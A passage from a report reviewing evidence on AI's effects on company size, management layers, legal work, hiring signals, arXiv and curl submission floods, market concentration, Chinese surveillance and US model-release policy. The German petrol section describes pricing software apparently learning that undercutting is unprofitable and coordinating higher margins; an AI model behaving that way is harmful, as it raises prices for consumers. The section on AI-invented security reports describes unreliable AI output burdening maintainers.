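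Reports about individual companies are weaker evidence still. *AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, 2025) names Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey among the companies removing layers of middle management. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) warns against treating such reports as evidence that AI caused the change, because the number of layers also changes with a firm's growth, restructuring, the wider economy and other technologies.

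Fewer managers could mean that workers decide more for themselves, or that software at headquarters decides for them, as at Mrs. Fields. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* examines this question in firms that adopted ordinary office software for assigning and tracking work. These firms went on to hire fewer managers per non-manager than firms that did not adopt it. Their job advertisements also asked for fewer managerial skills and put more weight on being able to work in a decentralised setting. The researchers conclude that the software reduced how much supervision people needed, rather than making each manager better at supervising. Workers gain decision rights if they need less supervision, but may not if their managers supervise better. Firms chose whether to adopt the software, however, so this evidence too falls short of proof.

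Some of the best causal evidence comes from programmers. Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues studied open-source developers when GitHub, a site for sharing code, gave some of them free access to its AI assistant Copilot. They compared developers just above and just below the cut-off for free access, and found that those with access shifted their work from project management towards coding. Developers so close to the cut-off should be alike in other ways, so Copilot probably caused the shift. But many open-source developers are volunteers who choose their own tasks, whereas an employee's boss may decide what she does with the time she no longer spends chasing colleagues.

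AI's early effect on spans of control may also be the opposite of its later one. In the model in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), spans shrink at first and widen only once AI has improved. One reason is that less skilled staff who use AI initially bring more problems to experts. A company that has already removed its managers then has nobody to deal with those problems. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, adds that spans may stop widening. If each employee takes up a tenth of a manager's time, she can manage 10 people. If AI handles everything except decisions that need a person, and these take up a fiftieth of her time per employee, she can manage 50 but never more. Farach, who works at Microsoft, assumes this minimum time per employee rather than measuring it, so nobody knows how close real firms are to it.

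### Smaller start-ups and people who launch alone

Any effect of AI on company size should appear first in new companies, which can organise themselves around AI from the start. Established companies have contracts, buildings and staff that they cannot change quickly.

HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* describes a study by Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning of nearly 2,900 start-ups that went through the investment programme Y Combinator between 2020 and 2024, and of tens of thousands of other venture-backed companies. Companies built around AI had about 25 per cent fewer workers than their peers and valuations at least as high. The founders chose to build around AI, and investors were eager to back AI companies in those years, so the correlation doesn't show that building around AI caused these differences. Valuations also reflect investors' expectations rather than a company's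 results so far.

NetChoice, a technology industry group, reports on a study of 21,559 American firms by the payments company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs. Firms that adopted AI intensively increased their staff by about 10.2 per cent over the next two years, while firms that spent trivial amounts on it showed no measurable change. This growth is compatible with start-ups being smaller than older rivals were at the same age, because a start-up might have 15 employees where an older rival had 20 and still grow by 10 per cent. NetChoice treats the growth as an answer to fears about lost jobs. AI may not have caused it, however, because firms that expect to grow have more reason to buy AI and more money to spend on it.

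Neither study settles whether firms are getting smaller in Coase's sense, because headcounts leave out AI agents and work bought from other companies.

Founding teams have shrunk too, but only slightly. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared new firms in areas with high and low exposure to AI, before and after ChatGPT's release. In the high-exposure areas, the average number of executives at a new firm fell by 0.016 from about 2.03, or one fewer executive for every 62 firms. The fall was concentrated among small firms. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected the whole country equally, but not of other changes that happened to favour the high-exposure areas.

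The change is much larger among people who launch products online. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) examines 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website for new digital products. Launches rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023. By 2025, launches by one person had grown nearly 90 per cent more than launches by teams. The shift towards working alone was greatest in categories where teams had been more common, such as financial technology, which suggests that AI did some of the work of a co-founder.

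However, few of these launches became lasting one-person firms. After ChatGPT's release, 97 per cent of products launched by one person had no update on the site within a year, compared with 95.1 per cent before. Teams' share of each day's ten highest-ranked products rose from 50 to 53 per cent, even though their share of all launches fell by two percentage points. Kim and colleagues infer that the best products still need the combined knowledge of several people.

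That inference is weaker than it looks, because teams' share of the top ten could have risen even if AI helped teams and individuals equally. The site had about 80 launches a day in 2022 and 113 in 2023, so the top ten became harder to reach. Teams already did better at higher ranks, with 38 per cent of the top 30 products before ChatGPT but 50 per cent of the top ten. The rankings also depend on votes, and a team of five has more friends to ask for votes than one person does.

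The study compares growth in solo product launches with growth in team launches, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally. But everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, and teams used it too. The study therefore gives fair evidence that AI favoured working alone over working in a team, but little evidence about how many people would have launched products without it.

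### Who does the legal work

Law is a good place to test Coase's comparison, because a company can employ its own lawyers or hire a law firm, and a person with a dispute can hire a lawyer or go to court alone. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) examines both choices in the United States.

Their model shows why AI need not bring work in-house. Suppose a company would have to spend $200,000 a year on a legal team before it handled a single contract. Each contract would then cost another $300 in-house, compared with $500 from a law firm. The team pays for itself if the company has at least

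200,000 ÷ (500 − 300) = 1,000

contracts a year. If AI cuts the in-house cost to $200, the threshold falls to 667. If AI also leads law firms to cut their price to $400, the threshold goes back up to 1,000. As with Coase's telephone, the result depends on which side's costs fall further.

The clearest change was among people who represent themselves. From 2005 to 2022, the share of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners in which a party had no lawyer ranged from 9.5 to 12.1 per cent a year. It was 11.4 per cent in 2023, 14.5 per cent in 2024 and 16.8 per cent in 2025. Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts, because a new fee or a change in how clerks kept records should affect both. Relative to the petitions, self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, or by 5.7 after the researchers allowed for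 an earlier upward trend.

Prisoners are an awkward comparison group. About nine in ten already represent themselves, so that share had little room to rise. It fell slightly, which makes the relative increase in ordinary cases look larger. But Zhang and colleagues still found the main result when they used odds, which allow for this lack of room. The odds that a party in an ordinary case had no lawyer rose by a factor of about 1.7 relative to prisoners' petitions.

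The kinds of case also fit the idea that AI helped people write their own complaints.

| Type of case | Plaintiffs without a lawyer, 2010–22 average | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% |
| Claims under various other statutes | 11.2% | 21.5% |
| Property | 20.2% | 24.7% |
| Contract | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| Intellectual property | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Social security | 6.4% | 4.0% |

Civil rights plaintiffs usually have to draft a long complaint. The share fell in social security appeals, where representatives with capped fees handle most claims. Filings did not rise in California's small-claims courts, where the complaint is a one-page form. This pattern makes the study considerably better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. But no court recorded which litigants used AI, and Zhang and colleagues leave the exact cause open.

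The rise in self-representation also does not mean that lawyers lost that work. Between 2022 and 2025, cases with a self-represented party grew by 86 per cent in the 89 districts, but cases in which everyone had a lawyer also grew, by 21 per cent. Household spending on legal services in 2025 was 12.1 per cent above its pre-pandemic trend, although most of that increase had happened by 2021. Some people who went to court alone might otherwise have dropped their claims, since AI makes it cheaper both to bring a small claim and to do without a lawyer.

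Companies, by contrast, showed no clear move towards doing their own legal work. Among lawyers employed by private organisations, the share working outside law firms and other legal-services businesses rose from 22.8 per cent in 2010 to 28.7 per cent in 2019, but was only 29.0 per cent in 2024. Nearly all of the increase came before ChatGPT, so it is little evidence of an effect of AI. Industries that used more AI also did not hire more in-house lawyers. That comparison is a weak test, because it counts AI use anywhere in a business, not just in its legal department, and because existing in-house lawyers could have taken on more work without companies hiring more of them.

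The hundred law firms with the highest revenue reported 13 per cent revenue growth in 2025. Billable hours at 50 of them rose by only 0.1 per cent, while their hourly rates rose by about 9 per cent. Hours grew faster at midsize firms, by roughly 5 per cent in the second half of the year. The revenue and hours figures are not exactly comparable because they cover different sets of firms, and revenue includes foreign offices and fees not charged by the hour.

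Zhang and colleagues suggest that clients sent more routine work to cheaper firms and kept the most expensive firms for work they could not easily move. Losing routine work can raise a firm's average rate even if none of its prices change. Suppose a firm bills 60 hours at $1,200 and 40 at $700, which averages $1,000. If it loses half of the cheaper hours, the average rises to $1,075. In their model, the firm may also raise its prices, because its remaining clients are less sensitive to price. A survey of law firms gives the explanation some support. Firms rated highest for using AI earned an average of $1.30 million per lawyer, while those rated lowest earned $1.61 million, so firms outside the very top may be using AI to compete for work.

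All the evidence about law firms is correlational, and clients had been moving work to cheaper firms since before generative AI. Hours billed for tax and patent work, which AI did fairly well in one test, had already fallen below their 2019 level by 2022. If AI does explain the recent shift in work between law firms, it has so far changed which firms get the work more than whether companies buy it from outside. Ownership would stay dispersed, and the top firms would earn more for the same hours.

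All three authors have a commercial interest in the tests of legal AI they cite, because they work for micro1, which produces three of them. Yang led the development of those three. The study's figures on courts, employment and revenue do not depend on the tests, but the tests are relevant to its suggestion that AI's inability to finish complex legal jobs reliably explains why companies have not brought work in-house. Other organisations' tests also suggest that AI is unreliable at such jobs, but that this could change quickly. On a test from the legal AI company Harvey, the share of tasks that the best system completed in full rose from about 7 per cent in May 2026 to 25 per cent in October. The data on in-house lawyers stop in 2024, so they cannot show how companies have responded to systems this capable.

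## Evidence from markets and public bodies when pricing, searching and filing get cheap

German petrol stations began using AI pricing software in about 2017, years before lawyers had chatbots that could draft a contract. Economists have therefore had time to study what happened when competing sellers automated their pricing. The evidence on easier searching and filing is more recent, and much of it is about congestion.

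### Petrol prices in Germany

No public record shows which German stations bought the software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred it from prices. Stations have had to report these in real time since 2013. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in a shorter article with the same title. For each station, the team measured how often the price changed each day, how fast it followed competitors' prices, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They then found the week in which each of these four measures changed most sharply. If at least two of those weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 per cent of stations met this test.

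Most of these changes happened in the summer of 2017, just as the software was becoming widely available. A new manager might also change two pricing habits at once, but managers are replaced all the time, so turnover is unlikely to explain why so many changes came that summer.

Stations that bought the software may also have differed from those that did not. A station might have bought it because a new housing estate had brought in customers, and its margin (the gap between the retail and wholesale price) might have risen anyway. The estimate therefore relies on the decisions of each brand's headquarters, which could help its stations adopt the software but had no reason to respond to one station's circumstances. Adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average by this estimate.

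The increase was not spread evenly. These figures come from a 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues.

| Stations in the area | Which of them adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | The only station | No clear change |
| Two | One | No change |
| Two | Both | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or 38% |

Stations with no competitors did not gain from the software, as they should have if it raised margins by forecasting demand better. Weaker competition is a more likely explanation. Where both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to respond to the other's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Margins started to rise only about a year after both had adopted it. That delay is consistent with the programs first having to learn that undercutting is unprofitable, as Calvano's did in simulations.

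The draft's data end in December 2018. Where both stations adopted in mid-2017, the data therefore cover only about half a year of higher margins, too little to show whether they lasted. The draft also tracked three habits instead of four and counted about 30 per cent of stations as adopters. The main result held in the later version, which found that margins rose by almost 40 per cent where every station in a small market had adopted.

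An extra 3.2 cents a litre adds €1.60 to the cost of a 50-litre tank, and stations achieved this increase without buying one another. Germany had made stations report their prices so that drivers could find cheap petrol, but the same data let a station's software detect a rival's price cut immediately. Clark and Ershov point out that most countries' competition law would not forbid this kind of coordination, because the companies don't communicate with each other. They suggest that authorities test pricing software in simulated markets and flag programs that punish price cuts. They know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

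### Rents and a shared pricing program

In late 2022 and early 2023, American renters alleged a more direct kind of coordination when they sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements in October 2026. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists the fund at $359,925,000. The settling companies also agreed to change their business practices but deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

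Governments have brought cases too. The District of Columbia reached settlements worth $9.3 million with two more landlords, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. Law360 also reports that the property manager Willow Bridge settled a federal case in North Carolina. In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage. Under its terms, the company's software would stop using landlords' confidential data to set their competitors' current rents, and RealPage could train its models on such data only once it was at least 12 months old.

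None of this shows how much the software raised rents, if it did, since companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. The case better illustrates how information can be concentrated while ownership stays dispersed, because one supplier collects data from thousands of separately owned buildings and recommends what each should charge. Clark and Ershov call such a supplier a hub. A regulator can limit the information a hub can collect, as the Justice Department proposed, but that would not have affected the German stations, which needed only public prices.

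### Applications that no longer show effort

An employer on the freelance hiring site Freelancer.com may get around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. Letters tailored to the job used to help employers choose. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that they were a sign of ability until language models let anyone produce one. In its model, if letters gave no information about ability, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. These effects are simulated, so actual hiring may have changed less.

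In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied a platform that gave some workers a tool for writing cover letters. The letters became better tailored to the jobs, but the correlation between tailoring and getting a callback fell by 52 per cent, and employers gave more weight to workers' past jobs. This shift helps someone with 50 completed jobs and hurts a beginner whose only advantage was a thoughtful letter. It may also strengthen the platform, because a worker who leaves for another site might have to start again without her record.

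*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) found a different pattern on Upwork, a rival platform. After ChatGPT's release, workers' profiles mattered less to clients in AI-exposed jobs, and price mattered more. But AI changed the work as well as the applications. A client may care less about a translator's experience if she expects every translator to use the same AI. Cui and colleagues studied a tool that only wrote letters, so their study is better evidence of what happens when applications become easier to write.

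*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved weaker applicants' letters without getting them more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence. In the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can even make skill easier to see under some conditions. This could happen if skilled people get more out of AI than others do.

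### Two papers a month

arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check what comes in. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions in the computer science category for AI grew more than sixfold over those two years, according to 闻乐 (2026), while those in other categories roughly doubled.

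On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, in every field. Rejected papers count toward the limit because they also take up moderators' time. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

Submissions reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap may still have kept out several thousand papers, because October is often busier than September. In 2024 submissions rose from 20,569 in September to roughly 24,000 in October, and the same percentage increase in 2026 would have produced about 47,000. However, one earlier year is a weak basis for an estimate, and some authors may have waited until November to submit.

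A cap on each person only limits people who submit many papers, so it has no effect if twice as many researchers each submit one. It also counts a paper only against the person who submits it, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns. Ten co-authors could submit two papers each, or 20 a month in total. The cap also restricts someone with three excellent papers as much as someone with three bad ones.

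arXiv's computer science section has also tried a more selective rule. The Decoder reports that it now requires review articles, which summarise other research and are easy to write with AI, to come with proof of acceptance elsewhere. That saves moderators' time by relying on checks that somebody else has already done. It also means that journals and conferences decide which reviews can appear in an archive that researchers use partly to avoid waiting for them.

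### Software flaws found faster than people can fix them

The maintainers of curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations, first faced a flood of false security reports and then a flood of accurate ones. The project used to pay people who found security flaws. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, writes that it paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws from 2019 onwards. The share of reports that proved real then fell from more than 15 per cent to under 5 per cent in 2025, as people reported flaws that AI had invented. The project ended the payments in early 2026.

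Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, says that false reports have almost disappeared since the spring. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a harder problem with hundreds of reports, all involving AI, that are mostly accurate. Each takes hours or days to assess, and ignoring them would leave users at risk. Filtering out nonsense therefore no longer helps much.

*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, before anyone fixed anything. Contrast Security has an interest in making unaided scanning look expensive, but even at five minutes per finding, review would cost far more than the scan.

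Companies that find flaws face the same bottleneck. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that its models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in important software, but people had been able to check only about 6,000 of them. By November the total was 37,966, and Anthropic's public record marked 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In the preceding eight weeks, the record had added 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes.

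VulnCheck, a security company, calls this a staggering failure. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) replies that some of the criticism misreads the figures, and notes that they omit flaws that Anthropic's partners find and quietly fix in their own software. Comparing the 217 flaws marked as fixed with all 37,966 findings is also misleading if most of the findings are still unchecked. VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed, so the record is probably out of date. Still, none of this suggests that repairs are keeping up with discovery.

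Anthropic's new service scans only projects that ask for it, so maintainers can choose when to receive reports. The service also leaves more of the checking to them. VulnCheck found that, of 34 published reports from the service, curl had judged 19 not to be security flaws, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and not yet ruled on the other nine.

### Who controls the queue

| Response | Example | Who gains a say | Who may lose |
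|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each person | arXiv's two papers a month | Whoever sets the number | People with many good papers |
| Fee or deposit | Charging AI agents to read web pages | Whoever sets the price | People short of money |
| Identity or past record | GitHub's limits on unfamiliar contributors | Whoever keeps the records | Newcomers |
| Approval from elsewhere | arXiv's rule for review articles | Journals and conferences | People they overlook |
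| AI screening | Employers' software that sorts applications | Whoever chooses or trains the AI | Unusual but good applicants |
| Automatic tests | curl's checks on proposed code | Whoever writes the tests | People whose work is hard to test |

Each response gives somebody power over who gets heard, but some leave more room for favouritism than others. arXiv's rule only requires counting to two, so anyone can check whether it was applied correctly, but an applicant rejected by an AI system usually can't tell why. Using one system everywhere makes this worse. If ten employers use independent systems that each wrongly reject 30 per cent of good applicants, a good applicant has about a six-in-a-million chance of being rejected by all ten. If they all use the same system, her chance is 30 per cent.

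Deposits deter bad submissions more than good ones. Suppose a project asks for $10 with each report and returns it if the flaw is real. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time loses $2 per report on average, while someone who is right 5 per cent of the time loses $9.50. The deposit discourages careless senders without anyone having to judge their character. But it would not reduce the number of accurate reports curl now receives, because those senders get their money back. Reducing the backlog of accurate reports requires more reviewers or better tools, and the companies that use curl for free could pay for both.

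Chiang explains that maintainers of a GitHub project can limit how many proposed changes a person has open at once, and exempt people who have an old enough account or enough accepted work. They can also stop outsiders from reporting problems publicly. An archive for social science papers now requires submitters to have an ORCID, a public identifier for researchers.

Checks like these reduce volume but do not show whether a contributor can be trusted. In two recent attacks that Chiang describes, malicious code came from already-trusted developer accounts. A rule that favours established contributors would have let those attackers through and turned away an honest beginner. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, expects outsiders to matter less because maintainers can run the same AI themselves and need help mainly from people whose judgement they already trust.

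Automatic tests avoid some of these problems because their results depend on the work, not on who submitted it. At curl, nobody has to read a proposed code change until it has passed about 200 automatic checks, and Stenberg says proposed changes have not overloaded the project the way security reports have. But this works only when a computer can check the result, and no equivalent test exists for a philosophy paper or a job applicant's honesty.

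Public bodies have fewer ways to limit who can file. A federal court cannot reserve lawsuits for people with a good record, even though more people now file without a lawyer. A government office that asks for comments on a proposed rule cannot easily limit them to people it knows. The US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules in 2017, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. AI can help such an office group repeated arguments, so that each argument counts once no matter how often it is sent. The office would then have to publish its grouping method, because otherwise people would have good reason to suspect that it had buried the objections it disliked.

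### Shops that admit agents and shops that block them

Online shops can also control whether AI agents get access, and their decisions affect which AI companies can compete. Agents' orders over the 2026 Black Friday weekend were tiny compared with the payments Stripe usually handles, so agents cannot have changed retail prices or the size of shops much. The early legal disputes over agents matter more, because they may determine how agents get access to shops once more people use them.

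LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* reports that in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon. Amazon accused Perplexity of entering its site without permission. But a shopper might have given the agent permission to use her account, so the dispute raises the question of whose permission counts. If the platform's permission is what counts, it can admit its own agent and block any that would compare its prices with other sellers'. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, so it has a commercial reason to exclude rivals as well as a security one.

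Shared standards could make it easier for shops to accept AI agents. LaMontagne reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for proving identity online, announced in April that it would work with Google and Mastercard on verifying agents and their payments. With such standards, a small shop could tell a real customer's agent from a fraudster's without depending on a large marketplace. But whoever certified the agents could also exclude some, so small developers would need a cheap way to get certified and an independent body to hear appeals.

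### How concentrated is the supply of AI?

A shopper who can bring her own agent still depends on whoever supplies the AI. Regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. American merger guidelines treat a market scoring over 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Part of the industry | Estimated shares in 2025 | Score |
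|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia, over 80% of sales | At least 6,400 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | About 1,500 |
| AI models bought by businesses | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | About 2,800 |

The cloud figures come from Synergy Research Group and the model figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. By these estimates, the chip market is far more concentrated than any of the markets built on it. Sales figures somewhat overstate Nvidia's position, because they leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Cloud computing falls below the threshold, but its three largest providers all develop AI models or own part of a company that does.

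Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that competition among AI developers was fierce but might not last. Training a leading model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Suppose training costs $5 billion and serving each customer costs $50 a year. The average cost per customer is $100 for a company with 100 million customers and $300 for one with 20 million. At a price of $150, the first makes $5 billion and the second loses $3 billion. Korinek and Vipra also warned that a company might use its control of one part of the industry, such as cloud computing, to favour its own products in another.

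However, the smaller company may not need to spend as much. If it can produce a similar model a few months later for $500 million, its average cost is $75, and it can undercut the leader. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the leading closed ones. The smaller company's ability to compete therefore depends largely on whether catching up remains much cheaper than leading. It might not if the leaders use their best models to speed up their own research and do not release them.

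No single company has taken over the market for AI models so far. Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on models fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025, while Anthropic's and Google's shares rose. The market is still concentrated in three main suppliers, but OpenAI's early lead gave it little of the lasting advantage that Korinek and Vipra feared. Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. Some of that drop came from better chips and software, which would have cut a monopolist's costs too, but a monopolist would have had less reason to pass on the savings.

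Low prices could also lead to concentration later. If competition pushes prices down to the cost of serving customers, developers can't recover the cost of training, and those without other income may run out of money. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like the American railway bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, bankers led by J. P. Morgan combined many bankrupt railways into a few large systems. In an AI bust, companies that earn billions from advertising or cloud computing could wait and buy data centres at a discount, while developers that rely on investors might have to sell.

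A bust can help newcomers too. When telecommunications companies failed in the early 2000s, they left behind so much fibre-optic cable that new internet businesses could move data very cheaply. After an AI bust, newcomers would have only a few years to benefit, because AI chips lose their value much faster than cable. A regulator that blocks the takeover of a failing developer cannot keep that developer in business, so it would also have to find another buyer for the data centres.

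## Evidence from governments and from dealings among AI developers

Governments both buy AI and regulate the companies that supply it. Chinese police forces were buying facial recognition years before ChatGPT, and the government kept records of the contracts. Economists can use these records to test whether AI helps rulers keep control.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined three kinds of records. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, sorted by prefecture (an area between a province and a county). They searched almost three million government contracts for purchases by police and other security agencies from any of 7,837 facial-recognition companies. They then used official registers to see what software these companies later released.

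When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as a local economic boom, might have caused both, so the researchers predicted each prefecture's unrest from its weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Weather affects whether people go out to protest but has little to do with police budgets. Purchases also rose after unrest predicted this way.

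It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually brings unrest, and tested if it had less effect where police already had more AI. Where the police's stock of AI was one standard deviation larger, the effect was about a quarter smaller, so weather that would normally bring 20 extra incidents would bring about 15. The margin of error just includes zero in the simplest version of the estimate, but not once the researchers allow for population. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result is probably not just a sign of better-run local government.

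The effect of weather on unrest was less than half as large where police had large stocks of both AI and cameras. But in average weather, those places had more unrest than others, perhaps because police had bought the equipment expecting unrest. The study is therefore better evidence that AI dampens sudden outbreaks than that it reduces unrest overall.

A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. This is some of the only direct evidence for the claim that AI lets rulers rely on fewer people who might refuse an order. But it covers only new recruits, and officers still have to act on what the AI cameras show.

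The suppliers also gained. Companies whose first government contract came from a security agency just after unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of almost half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers, although the program that sorted products by customer was only 72 per cent accurate. These companies were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies with other government contracts in similar places. But only 1 per cent of companies with such security contracts exported, and the estimate gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries, so it may mostly describe a few large ones.

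Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. They compared prefectures and left out nationwide events, so they cannot show whether facial recognition would stop a nationwide movement. Their results are also hard to apply to other states, because no independent court can forbid a Chinese police department from using the system, and voters cannot dismiss the mayor for buying it. The software might do less for a government that faced both constraints, and the study has no data from such a country.

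### Surveillance exports

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) later studied exports of the technology in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. An earlier round of their data covered 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with 136 importing countries, according to *China is exporting its AI surveillance state*. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI and more likely to get it from China, especially after unrest at home. In the 2023 version, Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern in AI from the United States or in other advanced technology from China, so the pattern is not simply a result of autocracies trading more with China.

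The imports coincided with a wider decline in the buyers' political institutions. This does not show that the cameras caused the decline, since a government already planning to weaken its courts also has good reason to buy surveillance equipment. The study is good evidence about who buys this technology, but much weaker evidence about its effects on them.

### Consultations and audits that use AI

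Governments can also use AI to learn what the public thinks. In 2015 vTaiwan, a consultation process run by volunteer programmers and the Taiwanese government, asked the public how to regulate Uber. It used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements but cannot reply to them. Software sorts voters into groups that think alike and highlights the statements that every group supports. The government drew on these when it wrote rules that let app-based taxis operate legally. By 2018 vTaiwan had taken up 26 issues and, by its supporters' count, the government had acted on more than 80 per cent of them. Nobody knows how many of these the government would have acted on without vTaiwan, and it was free to ignore the rest.

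Taiwan tried something closer to a citizens' assembly in March 2024. Its digital ministry sent text messages inviting people to discuss scam advertisements that used faked videos. About 450 people met online in groups of around ten, and AI helped run and summarise the discussions. Audrey Tang, the minister at the time, says about 85 per cent supported the resulting proposals. That July, parliament passed a law requiring platforms to check who their advertisers were.

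Many more people can take part when they only have to vote. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to cast more than a million votes, or about 130 each, on roughly 4,000 ideas for the area's future. Google's AI then summarised the results.

AI can also help citizens check on politicians. In 2017, volunteers in Brazil used a program called Rosie to examine the expense claims of members of the lower house. They reported more than 600 suspicious claims by over 200 members, but the chamber was responsible for deciding whether anyone had to repay the money.

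These cases measure how many people took part or what they found, and none has a comparison group as good as the Chinese prefectures. So there is better evidence that AI has strengthened a government than that it has strengthened citizens, partly because economists have studied the first question more carefully. The two uses also differ in that police can use facial recognition without anyone's agreement, whereas a consultation or an audit has an effect only if officials act on it.

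### Who may release a model in the United States

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony for that draft a few hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Trump signed the milder version 12 days later.

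The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a chaotic ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. In the meantime, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

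Critics with very different politics call this licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order set up compulsory preapproval in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". A Lawfare analysis from October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, also treats it as licensing in practice.

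Although the text of the order supports the administration, the administration's actions support its critics. However, under an ordinary licensing law the conditions would be public, so companies would know what they had to do and courts could check whether officials had followed the rules. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, and The Information reported in November that it was still refusing to release details. Officials therefore have more discretion than most licensing laws would give them. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes this as the administration's usual way of governing.

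Government discretion makes it hard to tell whether a decision was made for safety or political reasons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the government was punishing Anthropic, which had tried to insist on limits to the military use of Claude. The restriction on OpenAI counts somewhat against this explanation, since OpenAI was not part of that dispute. But OpenAI agreed to a limited launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw models it had already released. Published rules would let outsiders see whether the government was treating the two companies alike.

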